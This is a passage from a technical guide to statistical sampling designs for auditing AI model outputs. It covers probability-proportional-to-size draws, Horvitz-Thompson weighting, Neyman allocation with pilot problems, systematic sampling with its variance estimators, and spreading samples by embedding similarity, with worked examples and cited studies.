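An auditor can conclude very little about the whole archive from the reviewed outputs alone. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculate how many failures an archive could contain if nothing is known about the unreviewed outputs. With 16 failures in 400 reviews, the archive could contain anywhere from 16 to 23,616 failures, or 0.07% to 98.4% of its outputs. Drawing the reviewed outputs at random lets the auditor narrow this range to a few percentage points.

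In *haphazard selection*, the auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid conscious bias. In *block selection*, the auditor takes a run of consecutive items, such as the first 400 outputs in the log. An appendix to ISA 530 rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling and advises against block selection in most cases because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

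The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has a more permissive standard, AS 2315. It lists haphazard and random-based selection as two ways to get a representative sample. But it also covers nonstatistical sampling, in which auditors rely on judgment and don't calculate a margin of error. An auditor who wants to publish a failure rate with a confidence interval cannot use nonstatistical sampling.

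A block of consecutive outputs is a poor sample even if the auditor chooses the starting point at random. If the log is sorted by family, 400 consecutive outputs come from only seven or eight of the 400 families. At ρ = 0.2, they provide about as much information as 30 independent reviews. If the log is sorted by time, the block may include more families but only one version of the model.

### Giving large families a larger chance

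When families differ in size, drawing them with equal chances and reading ten outputs from each gives outputs from small families a higher chance of being read. This biased Qiu's samples of programming tasks.

The auditor can correct this by drawing families with *probability proportional to size*. Let N be the number of outputs in the archive, a the number of families to draw, m the number of outputs to read in each, and Mᵢ the size of family i. The chance that an output enters the sample is the chance of drawing its family, multiplied by the chance of drawing the output from that family:

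(a × Mᵢ/N) × (m/Mᵢ) = am/N

The size of the family cancels out. With 40 families of ten reviews each from 24,000 outputs, every output has a 1 in 60 chance:

| Size of family | Chance of drawing the family | Chance of drawing an output from it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 10 in 300 | 1 in 60 |
| 60 | 10% | 10 in 60 | 1 in 60 |
| 12 | 2% | 10 in 12 | 1 in 60 |

One way to make this draw is to line up the families end to end, pick a random starting point among the first 600 outputs, and take the family at that point and at every 600th output after it. A family of 300 outputs covers half of a 600-output interval, so it has a 50% chance of being drawn.

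Families with more than 600 outputs would need a selection chance above 100%. The auditor should always include these families, treat each as a stratum, and sample 1 in 60 of its outputs. Families with fewer than ten outputs cannot supply ten reviews, so the auditor should merge them with similar families before the draw.

Drawing families with equal chances and reading a fixed share of each, such as one output in six, also gives every output the same chance of being reviewed. But a family of 300 then requires 50 reviews and a family of 12 requires two. The total workload therefore depends on which families are drawn, whereas drawing by size keeps it fixed.

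### A test of breadth at a fixed budget

Gan and colleagues measured how much an audit gains by spreading a fixed number of responses more widely. They put 200 statements about stereotypes to eight language models, using 360 templates. There were 20 templates for each of 18 conditions, such as asking the model to answer as a data scientist or in an indignant tone. This produced 72,000 responses per model. A model's bias score is the share of its responses that endorsed the stereotype.

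They then drew samples of 200 responses per model in three ways, 10,000 times each, and compared the sample scores with the scores from all 72,000:

- The concentrated design used one random template with all 200 statements.
- The simple random design drew 200 of the 72,000 responses.
- The stratified design drew one random template from each of the 18 conditions and used it with 11 or 12 statements.

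| Design | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order | Average difference between two repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% | 14.36 |
| Simple random | 1.86 | 4.8% | 2.63 |
| Stratified | 1.75 | 5.5% | 2.48 |

An audit with one template puts about six of the 28 possible pairs of eight models in the wrong order on average, compared with one or two for the other designs. Most of the gain comes from covering more conditions. When Gan and colleagues varied the number of conditions but kept the total at 200 responses, the average error fell from 10.63 points with one condition to 6.28 with four, 3.80 with nine and 1.85 with all 18.

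Stratifying by condition added only 0.11 points of accuracy over simple random sampling, and the ranking of the models was slightly worse. One likely reason is that the stratified samples used only 18 templates, while a simple random sample of 200 responses uses about 154 on average. If responses to the same template resemble each other, this repetition offsets some of the benefit of covering every condition. Drawing a new template for each statement would avoid this.

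The test measures how well a sample recovers the average over these templates. Gan and colleagues did not choose the conditions from records of real use, so the scores don't estimate what users see. Software extracted the answers, and endorsements were much more common than the rare failures that a safety audit looks for. Relying on one template should also be risky in such an audit, but the exact errors may differ.

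### Oversampling suspect outputs

Giving every output an equal chance of selection is often wasteful when the auditor has some idea where the failures are. Suppose a keyword filter flags 2,400 of the 24,000 outputs because they mention drug doses. Unknown to the auditor, 600 of the flagged outputs (25%) and 360 of the other 21,600 (1.7%) are failures. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 40 flagged outputs, of which about ten would be failures.

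The auditor could instead read 200 outputs from each group. A typical result would be 50 failures among the flagged outputs and three among the rest. The raw rate of 53 in 400, or 13.3%, is far too high because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the archive. To correct it, the auditor divides each failure by the inclusion probability of the output:

estimated failures in the archive = Σ (1 / inclusion probability), summed over the failures in the sample

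A flagged output had a 1 in 12 chance of being sampled, so each flagged failure in the sample counts as 12. An unflagged output had a 1 in 108 chance, so each unflagged failure counts as 108. With 50 flagged and 3 unflagged failures in the sample, the estimate is 50 × 12 + 3 × 108 = 924 failures, or 3.9% of the archive.

Statisticians call this the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, after a 1952 paper. It is right on average because a failure with a 1 in 12 chance of entering the sample counts as 12 if it is selected and 0 if it isn't, which averages out to 1. An inaccurate filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every output has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

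#### The cost of very unequal weights

The table shows what the auditor can expect from several ways of dividing the 400 reviews.

| Flagged + other outputs reviewed | Failures found, on average | Effective sample size by Kish's formula | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 16 | 400 | 0.97 |
| 40 + 360 (proportional) | 16 | 400 | 0.91 |
| 109 + 291 (Neyman) | 32 | 348 | 0.78 |
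| 200 + 200 (equal) | 53 | 244 | 0.86 |
| 360 + 40 | 91 | 49 | 1.83 |

The method in the last row finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate. Each of the 40 unflagged reviews represents 540 outputs. About half the time, none of the 40 is a failure and the estimate is around 2.5%. One failure among the 40 raises the estimate to around 4.8%.

Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are:

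effective sample size = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²)

The formula describes the loss of precision when the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. If they are related, it can overstate the loss. For the equal split, it gives an effective sample size of 244. A sample of 244 independent reviews would have a standard error of 1.25 points, but the actual standard error is 0.86 because the split put more reviews where outcomes vary most. An auditor can use the formula as a warning of extreme weights, but should calculate the margin of error from the sampling design.

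### Three ways to divide reviews among strata

*Equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number of reviews. *Proportional allocation* gives each a number proportional to its size. *Neyman allocation* also takes into account how much the outcomes vary within the stratum, and gives the most precise overall estimate possible for a fixed number of reviews:

reviews in stratum h = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NₖSₖ

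Here n is the total number of reviews, Nₕ is the size of stratum h, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of its outcomes. The sum runs over all the strata. In the example, Sₕ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, for the flagged outputs and 0.128 for the rest, so 109 of the 400 reviews go to the flagged outputs.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show where the formula comes from by adding one review at a time. Apart from a constant, the variance of the estimate is the sum of Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ over the strata, where nₕ is the number of reviews in stratum h. One more review in that stratum lowers the sum by

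Nₕ²Sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1))

Giving each new review to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most gives the best allocation for any total number of reviews. These reductions are roughly equal across strata when nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ, which is Neyman's rule. If reviews take longer in some strata, the auditor divides NₕSₕ by the square root of the time per review in each stratum.

#### Using a model's confidence to form strata

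Choi and colleagues compared the three allocations in an October 2026 paper. They asked GPT-5.5 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and had it state how confident it was in each answer. They divided the answers into bands by confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits, each time drawing a random sample from every band and revealing which of the sampled answers were correct. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%.

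With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for ideal Neyman allocation. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse than ignoring confidence. GPT-5.5 was highly confident in most of its answers, so equal allocation put many labels in bands with few answers and too few labels in the bands that determined the result.

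In the drug dose example, equal allocation beat proportional allocation because the small stratum contained most of the failures. An auditor who doesn't know whether a small stratum contains most of the failures can use proportional allocation, which is usually at least as precise as simple random sampling and doesn't require knowing the variance in each stratum. In this experiment, Neyman allocation was only 0.05 points better than proportional allocation, even though it used the true variances, which no real auditor has.

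The models in the study were often badly overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates, because the auditor uses confidence only to sort the answers into bands and then measures each band's accuracy from a random sample. The bands improve precision if accuracy differs between them, even when the stated percentages are wrong.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. Strata based on predicted accuracy made estimates up to about ten times as efficient on some data sets but no more efficient on others. Neyman allocation with estimated variances sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one set of photographs, it assigned too few labels to images on which the classifier was nearly certain, even though the classifier's accuracy on those images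 varied considerably.

### How a small pilot misleads Neyman allocation

If the pilot reviews in a stratum include no failures, the stratum's estimated standard deviation is zero, so Neyman's formula assigns it no further reviews. In the drug dose example, with ten pilot reviews per stratum, this would happen to the unflagged outputs 85% of the time, even though they contain 360 failures.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated an archive of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. They tried budgets from 100 to 2,000 reviews. The squared error was 3.8 to 37.9 times that of ideal Neyman allocation when the allocation relied directly on a small pilot, and 1.4 to 1.5 times with equal allocation.

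The same thing happened with real data when Morikawa and colleagues sorted online comments into strata by a text classifier's confidence in its labels and counted its mistakes. The squared error of the pilot-based method was 1.3 times the ideal with 100 labels but 15.7 times the ideal with 2,000, because the extra labels kept going to the wrong strata.

In their simulations, starting with five to ten observations per stratum removed nearly all of this error for continuous outcomes, such as scores on a scale. Rare failures are harder to handle because ten pilot reviews often contain none.

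Morikawa and colleagues propose a method that accounts for uncertainty in the variances. Before each review, it randomly draws a plausible variance for each stratum, based on the reviews so far, and picks the stratum where another review would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few reviews has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still has a chance of being picked. In the simulation with five strata, the squared error was at most about 15% above the ideal. The method requires the result of each review before choosing the next, which is awkward if several people work in parallel.

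Choi and colleagues describe a simpler two-round method. The auditor reviews ten outputs per stratum, then adds half a failure and half a good output to each stratum's count. If all ten are good, the estimated failure rate is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and the standard deviation is 0.21 instead of zero. With three failures among the ten flagged outputs in the drug dose example, about 305 of the remaining 380 reviews would go to the unflagged outputs, which is close to the ideal.

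To keep the final estimate unbiased, Choi and colleagues count the failures found in the pilot, estimate the failures in the rest of the stratum from the second round alone, and add the two numbers.

Even a well-tuned sampling plan can be much less precise than one based on the true variances. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* divided repeated model responses among test tasks for 107 combinations of model and test. Knowing the true variances would have cut the variance of the score by about 60% compared with an equal split. Using the raw pilot results cut it by 5.7% to 8.5%, even after tuning with hindsight. A method that pooled information across tasks cut it by 12.8% to 33.6%. These responses were scored automatically. An audit of rare failures with a few hundred human reviews would have much less information to pool.

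Morikawa and colleagues also warn that an allocation designed for the overall average may assign very few reviews to small groups where failures matter a great deal, so they recommend a minimum number of reviews per stratum. If there were only 100 flagged outputs and they concerned children's medicines, the auditor might review all of them, even if Neyman's formula assigned fewer.

### Risk-weighted sampling in daily use

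Pinterest, a site where people share images, has used unequal chances every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Its target is the share of all views that went to violating content on a given day. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

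number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant lets items with very low scores still enter the sample. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model labels most of the sample, and people check a random subset of its labels.

Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimate for the preference for risky items. At the same labeling budget, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone, depending on the kind of violation. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimates against a full count.

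Dobi and colleagues explored how strongly to favour risky items in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. They raised the risk score to different powers and drew 10,000 items each time:

- With a power of 0, which ignores the risk score, violations made up 0.5% of the sample.
- With a power of 1, they made up 1.9%, and the confidence interval was about 46% narrower.
- With a power of 2, the interval narrowed by about another 15%, but Kish's effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels.
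- With a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1.

At high powers, a violation with a low risk score almost never enters the sample, but gets a very large weight when it does. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest power that finds enough violations. They also made the risk scores less accurate to simulate safety models going out of date. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration.

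An auditor of model outputs could do the same with scores from an automated safety filter. But Pinterest draws individual items, and its published tests don't cover families of related prompts. If the filter gives high scores to whole families, a risk-weighted sample may contain many outputs from the same few families. To prevent this, the auditor can limit the number of outputs drawn from each family and calculate the inclusion probabilities with that limit in place.

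## Taking every k-th output from an ordered list

Systematic sampling needs only one random number, while simple random sampling needs one for every output in the archive. The auditor puts the archive in order and divides its size by the number of reviews to get the *interval*, k. The auditor then picks a random start between 1 and k, and reviews the output at that position and every k-th output after it. For 24,000 outputs and 400 reviews, the interval is 60. With a start of 17, the auditor reads outputs 17, 77, 137 and so on up to 23,957.

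There are 60 possible samples, one for each start, and every output belongs to exactly one of them. Each output therefore has a 1 in 60 chance of being selected. If the auditor sorts the outputs in the running example by family, each step of 60 moves from one family to the next, and the sample contains one output from each of the 400 families.

When families differ in size, each gets its proportional share of reviews, rounded up or down. If k is 60, a family of 90 gets one or two reviews, and a family of 12 gets one in a fifth of the possible samples and none in the rest. Five families of 12 listed in a row always get one review between them, so it helps to list similar small families together.

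The start has to be random. An auditor who always reads the first output of each family gives the other 59 no chance of selection, and repeating the audit doesn't correct this. Venrick (1978), in *Systematic Sampling in a Planktonic Ecosystem*, tested fixed sampling depths on nine chlorophyll depth profiles from the North Pacific. One set of depths, chosen with full knowledge of the profiles, overestimated the total in eight of the nine, though it was still more accurate than four stratified random designs, with a mean squared error of 0.31 compared with 0.57 to 1.66. Another set was 4.0% too low over the first three days and 3.7% too high over the last four. Venrick concluded that such errors would average out through natural changes in the water only over several days, or 100 to 200 km. If every family in a test suite starts with the template writer's own example, the errors from always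 reading the first output may never average out.

### Lists that do not divide evenly

With 450 reviews instead of 400, the interval would be 53.3. The auditor can handle the fraction in three ways:

- Round the interval down to 53 and accept a sample of 452 or 453 outputs, depending on the start.
- Keep the exact interval, pick a random start between 0 and 53.3, add 53.3 repeatedly and round each result up to a whole position. This always gives 450 outputs.
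- Treat the list as a circle, start at any of the 24,000 positions and take every 53rd output until there are 450, continuing from the top after the end of the list.

All three methods give every output the same chance of selection. If the auditor instead starts within the first 53 outputs, takes every 53rd one after that, and stops after 450 reviews, the last 150 outputs can never be selected. In a list sorted by time, those might be the only ones from the newest version of the model.

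### Why the order matters so much

Wolter (1983), in *An Investigation of Some Estimators of Variance for Systematic Sampling*, a US Census Bureau report, gives the variance of a systematic sample's average as

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρₛ]

Here σ² is the variance of a single outcome in the whole archive, n is the number of reviews, and ρₛ is the intraclass correlation between outputs in the same possible sample. This is the design effect formula again, with possible samples in place of families. Each possible sample is a cluster of 400 outputs, and the auditor draws one of the 60.

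Because the formula multiplies ρₛ by 399, even very small values affect the variance substantially. A correlation of 0.0025 doubles it, and −0.0025 almost eliminates it. When the auditor sorts the running example by family and the order within families is arbitrary, ρₛ is about −0.0005. This reduces the variance by a fifth, the same reduction already calculated for one review per family.

*Systematic Sampling*, a set of lecture notes by Shalabh, explains why a mixed sample is good. The archive's total variance is fixed, and it splits into variance within the possible samples and variance between their averages. The more the outputs within each sample differ, the less the samples' averages can differ.

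Two lists of 12 outputs show both extremes. In each list, 1 marks a failure and 0 marks a good output. The interval is 4, so each sample has three outputs.

| | 1111 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from start 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sample from start 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| True failure rate | 33.3% | 25% |
| ρₛ | −0.5 | 1 |
| Standard error, systematic (points) | 0 | 43.3 |
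| Standard error, simple random (points) | 24.6 | 22.6 |

In the first list, the failures sit together and every starting point gives the right answer. In the second, the failures are exactly one interval apart, so the auditor's sample contains either only failures or no failures. Rearranging the second list as 1110 0000 0000 lowers the systematic standard error from 43.3 to 14.4 points, although the outputs are the same.

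Wolter shows how the pattern of incomes along a list depends on how the list is sorted, using data on workers in the ten largest US metropolitan areas. Incomes rose along the list when workers were sorted by the typical income of their neighbourhood, and formed distinct steps when they were sorted by race, sex and age. Incomes looked random in the usual geographical order, where a systematic sample has little advantage over a simple random one.

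An auditor can sort an archive by family, by time or by a risk score from an automated filter. Sorting by time spreads the reviews evenly over the period, which is useful if a developer changed the model partway through. Sorting by risk score helps only if the score separates failures well. Suppose the failure rate climbs steadily from 0% at one end of the list to 8% at the other. Taking every 60th output covers this range almost evenly, but the variance of the estimated failure rate is only 1.4% lower than with simple random sampling. The reduction is small because 92% of outputs are good even at the risky end, so most of the uncertainty comes from which individual outputs the auditor happens to read.

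### Loops in the archive

A program that fills in templates can easily produce something like the second list. Suppose the program fills each of the 400 templates with the same 60 drugs in the same order, and failures depend on the drug. Three of the drugs each cause a failure in 320 templates, which gives 960 failures, or 4%, as before.

If the auditor sorts by template and takes every 60th output, all 400 outputs concern the same drug. For 57 of the 60 possible starting points, the sample contains no failures, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. For the other three, 80% of the sampled outputs are failures. The standard error is 17.4 percentage points, so the 400 reviews provide about as much information as one independent review.

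An unsorted list can also cause problems if a loop generated it. Suppose the program produced one output from each of the 400 templates, then a second from each, and so on for 60 rounds, and the auditor uses this order. Because 60 and 400 are both divisible by 20, taking every 60th output selects 20 outputs from each of only 20 templates. If the templates are in arbitrary order, this is no better than a two-stage sample of 20 families, with a standard error of about 2 points. An interval of 61 has no common factor with 400, so each of the 393 or 394 sampled outputs comes from a different template.

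The auditor can look for loops before anyone reviews an output. The archive list already records each output's template, inserted words and time, so the auditor can build all 60 possible samples and compare their contents. In the drug example, a table showing which drugs appear for each starting point would reveal the problem immediately.

A numerical check can reveal loops that the labels don't show. Wolter advises testing variance formulas on a second variable that is related to the outcome and known for every unit. In an archive of outputs, that variable could be output length or a flag from a keyword filter. If the filter flags 10% of the archive, the flagged share in simple random samples of 400 would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the share varies much more than that across the 60 possible samples, the order probably contains a loop. The check can still miss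 a loop that affects failures but not flags.

The auditor can more easily prevent the problem by sorting by family and then shuffling the outputs within each family, using a recorded random seed. Position 17 then holds an unrelated output in each family, so a loop can't line up with the interval. Shuffling the entire archive would also remove loops, but taking every 60th output would then give a simple random sample, which doesn't guarantee one review per family.

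### Evidence from field surveys

McGarvey and colleagues measured how much systematic sampling helps when things cluster. They simulated six populations of organisms, including some that lived only in patches of suitable habitat, some that gathered in dense circular groups, and some that did both. Each survey counted the organisms in 100 strips, called transects, placed either at random or on an even 10-by-10 grid. Over 10,000 repetitions, the variance of the grid's estimates was between one-third and one-fifth of the variance with random placement. A random survey would therefore need three to five times as many transects for the same precision. Patchy habitat produced this advantage even when the organisms didn't group together within the patches.

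A test on a real map gave similar results. In *A study of variance estimation methods for systematic spatial sampling*, Strand (2017) divided mainland Norway into 350,514 squares of one square kilometre, whose land cover was already shown on a national map. Strand calculated all 100 possible samples that take every tenth square in both directions. For seven kinds of land cover, the true variance of the systematic estimate was 30% to 85% of what the simple random formula gave.

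These results are only an analogy for prompt families. In the running example, sorting by family lowers the variance by 20%, far less than the 67% to 80% in the simulations. Reviewing one output per family lowers the variance by a fraction of roughly ρ, so ρ would have to be about two-thirds to reduce the variance to a third. The mathematics templates and maintenance questions described earlier have values that high, but the programming tasks from shared repositories have much lower ones.

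One reason for the difference is that a transect can contain many organisms. Its count averages out some of the luck of where individual organisms are, which leaves differences between places as the main source of error. A reviewer who reads one output gets a single yes or no. An auditor also has to choose an order for the list, and may choose one that has little to do with failures. (Sampling by similarity in several dimensions is a closer match to the field grids.)

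### Estimating the error from a single start

The error of a systematic sample comes from the choice of start, and the auditor has tried only one. Strand explains that each start selects one ready-made part of the population, so the survey has a sample size of 1. The usual variance formulas divide by the sample size minus one, which here is zero. Estimating the variance from the 400 reviewed outputs therefore requires an assumption about the unreviewed outputs between them.

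The two lists of 12 show that the standard error formula for simple random sampling can be badly wrong here. In the first list, every sample contains one failure in three outputs, so the true standard error is zero, but the formula gives 28.9 points. In the second list, all three outputs in a sample have the same result, so the formula gives zero when the true value is 43.3 points.

Wolter compared eight variance formulas on seven kinds of artificial population and eight real ones. For one of the fullest discussions of estimating variance from such samples, Wolter refers readers to *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977). When a simulated population had a cycle of 50 and the sampling interval was also 50, all eight formulas greatly underestimated the variance. A 95% confidence interval from the simple random sampling formula contained the true average only 14% of the time. If the sampling interval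 is half as long as the cycle, the true variance is tiny, but the formulas give large estimates.

#### Differences between neighbours

For general use, Wolter prefers formulas based on successive differences. The auditor keeps the sample in list order and compares each result with the next:

variance ≈ (1 − n/N) × Σ(difference between neighbours)² / [2n(n − 1)]

For failures, the sum is the number of times the result changes from good to bad or back. If a sample of 400 has 16 failures, with none at either end of the list and no two next to each other, there are 32 changes and the standard error is 0.99 points. If the same 16 failures form five unbroken runs, there are only 10 changes and the standard error drops to 0.56 points. Under this formula, long runs count as evidence that the list puts similar outputs together, which is when systematic sampling works well.

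For a list of 6,500 fuel oil dealers sorted by payroll, the simple random sampling formula gave nearly three times the true variance of average sales. The formula based on successive differences came much closer. For lists with a steady trend, Cochran suggests taking differences of the differences, which cancel the trend. Wolter disagrees and argues that the trend belongs in the calculation, because a sample with a late start differs from one with an early start.

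Successive differences don't help much in the running example if the families are in arbitrary order. Neighbours in the sample then come from unrelated families, and the formula gives a standard error of about 0.97 points on average. The true value is 0.87, so the formula errs on the side of caution.

#### Formulas that rely on correlation

McGarvey and colleagues tested ten published variance formulas and three new ones on their simulated populations. Two that correct for the correlation between transects were the most accurate, and both did much better than successive differences. One was the formula that Wolter calls v8. It multiplies the simple random variance by

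1 + 2/ln(r) + 2/(1/r − 1)

where r is the correlation between neighbours in the sample, as long as r is above zero. At r = 0.44, the factor is about 0.135. None of the 13 formulas was free of bias, however. McGarvey and colleagues conclude that systematic designs give narrower intervals in clustered populations, while random designs let the surveyor estimate the width without bias.

Strand found that v8 can fail badly on real data. The table compares the average variance from each formula with the true variance across the seven kinds of land cover.

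| Formula | Estimated variance as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|
| Simple random | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Groups of four neighbouring squares, treated as strata | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Model of how differences grow with distance | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| v8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

v8 was too low for every kind of land cover. It assumes that correlation falls with distance along a particular exponential curve, and Strand thinks that the Norwegian landscape probably doesn't follow it. An auditor can't assume that an archive does either. Since a formula that is too low makes a failure rate look more certain than it is, v8 is a poor choice for a safety audit.

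#### Fewster's estimator

Fewster, in *Variance estimation for systematic designs in spatial surveys*, takes a different approach and models the whole survey region. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the counts from the search strips, to estimate how density changes across the region.
2. Cut the region into many thin slices, called "striplets", and use the curve to estimate the chance that an animal is in each slice.
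3. For many possible starting positions, work out how many animals the survey would find on average and how much that number would vary by luck.
4. Add the variance of the averages across starting positions to the average variance due to luck.

Fewster applied this to a survey of spotted hyenas in the Serengeti, with 29 parallel search lines 2 km apart. In the wet season, observers saw 186 groups. The standard error of the estimated density was 20% of the estimate with the simple random formula, 17% with neighbouring lines treated as strata, and 11% with striplets. Simulations designed to resemble the real survey supported the 11% figure. In the dry season, observers saw only 53 groups, with no sign of clustering, and all the methods gave standard errors between 19% and 23% of the estimate.

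The method can also underestimate the variance when animals are extremely clustered. In one simulation with 20 search lines that covered half of the region, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time. With 40 lines, that figure rose to 94%.

To use it on an archive, an auditor would fit a curve to the failure rate along the list. That makes sense for a list sorted by time or risk score, but not for families in arbitrary order, which have no smooth curve to fit. Even on a sorted list, sixteen failures would give only a rough curve. Fewster's animals also move between surveys, so the calculation includes variation that a fixed archive doesn't have. The calculation is better suited to an audit of how the model would behave if it answered again.

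#### Several random starts

An auditor can avoid these assumptions by drawing several systematic samples. Instead of one start and an interval of 60, the auditor picks ten different random starts between 1 and 600 and takes every 600th output from each. This gives ten samples of 40. If *b* is the number of starts, the variance of their overall average is approximately

Σ(rate of each sample − overall rate)² / [*b*(*b* − 1)]

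Suppose the ten samples contain 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 failures. The overall rate is 4%, with a standard error of 0.76 points. Because there are only ten samples, the auditor should extend the interval 2.26 standard errors on each side of the rate instead of the usual 1.96, which gives about 2.3% to 5.7%. *Two dimensional systematic surveys*, a guide to such designs, points out that the number of starts is usually small, so the variance estimate is imprecise.

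The starts must be separate random draws. *On Splitting a Systematic Sample for Variance Estimation* (Koop, 1971) showed that taking one systematic sample and splitting it into halves afterwards can severely bias the variance estimate. In the drug example, both halves would be about the same drug, so they would agree almost perfectly.

Using several starts also makes the sample less evenly spread. At an interval of 600, each start reaches only every tenth family, and two starts may select from the same families. Ten starts cover about 65% of the families on average, hardly more than the 64% for simple random sampling. Wolter cites a 1957 study by Gautschi that found that several starts can make the estimate less precise.

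### One random output from each family

When families are all the same size, the auditor can draw one output at random from each instead of using a fixed interval. For families of 60, this is equivalent to shuffling within families and taking every 60th output. The sample still covers every family, and a loop has almost no effect on it because each family's draw is independent of the others. In the archive with the 60 drugs, the standard error is 0.98 points, compared with 17.4 for taking every 60th output in the original order.

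Like a systematic sample, one review per family provides no estimate of its own error, but the problem is less serious. If the auditor pairs up families and estimates the variance from the difference between the two results in each pair, any real difference between the families raises the estimate, so on average it is too high, never too low. After a systematic draw from an unshuffled list, the estimate could be too high or too low.

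Auditors who need an unbiased estimate of the error can pair up families before the draw and take two random outputs from the combined 120. This costs little precision:

| How the auditor draws 400 outputs | Families covered | Standard error, running example | Standard error, archive with the drug loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60th, sorted by family but not shuffled | 100% | 0.87 if the order within families is arbitrary | 17.4 |
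| One at random from each family | 100% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Two at random from each pair of families | 75% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Simple random sample | 64% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Drawing two outputs from each pair of families also gives better precision and coverage than the earlier plan of reading two outputs from each of 200 families.

The same idea works when there are more families than reviews. With 2,000 families of 12, the auditor can sort similar families together, cut the list into 400 blocks of 60 consecutive outputs, and draw one output at random from each block, or two from each block of 120. It also works while the model is still running and the final length of the archive is unknown. For each new block of 60 responses, the software picks a random number from 1 to 60 and sends the response at that position to a reviewer.

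## Spreading the sample by similarity and following up around failures

Taking every k-th output from a list spreads the sample along one property, such as family or date, because a list has only one order. But outputs can resemble each other in many ways. Family labels may also be missing, as in many logs of real use, or too broad, as when one topic covers thousands of unrelated prompts. In these cases, the auditor can borrow sampling designs that surveyors use on maps.

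The numbers in an output's embedding can serve as coordinates. The distance between two outputs with coordinates x and y is the ordinary one from geometry:

distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

Tillé and Wilhelm (2016) note in *Probability Sampling Designs* that sampling designs made for maps work with any variables known for every unit, such as the turnover, profit and staff numbers of businesses. In *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods*, Greene and Dasgupta (2026) give an example closer to an audit, which is estimating the average grade of a large set of essays. Essays with similar sentence lengths and variety of words probably get similar grades, so a sample spread evenly over both features gives a more precise estimate of the average.

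Greene and Dasgupta add that the variables must be on comparable scales. If the auditor includes each output's length in characters alongside coordinates that run from −1 to 1, length will determine almost every distance. Jauslin and Tillé (2019), in *Spatial Spread Sampling Using Weakly Associated Vectors*, suggest the Mahalanobis distance for such variables, which rescales them and avoids counting the same information twice when two of them are correlated.

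Responses should not define families, but the auditor can use them to spread the sample. The responses' positions only affect which outputs the design tends to draw together. Every output keeps its 1 in 60 chance of selection, so the estimate is still right on average.

### When spreading improves the estimate

Spreading helps only if neighbours tend to have the same outcome. A formula in Tillé and Wilhelm's review explains why. When every output has the same inclusion probability π and the sample size is fixed, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

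variance = (1/N²) × Σ (1 − joint probability/π²)

The sum covers only pairs of one failure and one good output, because pairs with matching outcomes contribute nothing. The joint probability is the chance of drawing both outputs in a pair. Every sample of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, so a design that rarely draws close pairs must draw distant ones more often. Spreading the sample this way lowers the variance if the mixed pairs are mostly distant. If failures are scattered regardless of distance, it gives about the same precision as simple random sampling.

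The auditor can check this with outputs that people have already reviewed. Suppose an earlier audit reviewed 2,000 of the 24,000 outputs in a similar archive and found 80 failures (4%). Two random outputs agree (both good or both failures) 92.3% of the time. If near neighbours agree 93.4% of the time, the difference looks negligible, but only because most outputs are good. It is easier to see if the auditor starts from the failures:

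| Outputs compared with each failure | Share that also fail | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Its nearest reviewed neighbour | 25% (20 of 80) | 0.22 |
| Its five nearest reviewed neighbours | 17% (68 of 400) | 0.14 |
| Random outputs | 4% | 0 |

The correlation is the share in the middle column minus the overall failure rate, all divided by one minus the overall failure rate. The second row is the better guide for a sample of 400, in which each review represents 60 outputs. The earlier audit reviewed one output in 12, so five reviewed neighbours also span about 60 outputs. A correlation of 0.14 suggests that spreading would lower the variance by roughly 14%. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, the auditor can shuffle the 80 failures among the 2,000 outputs many times and recount after each shuffle. On average, only about three failures per shuffle will have a failing nearest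 neighbour.

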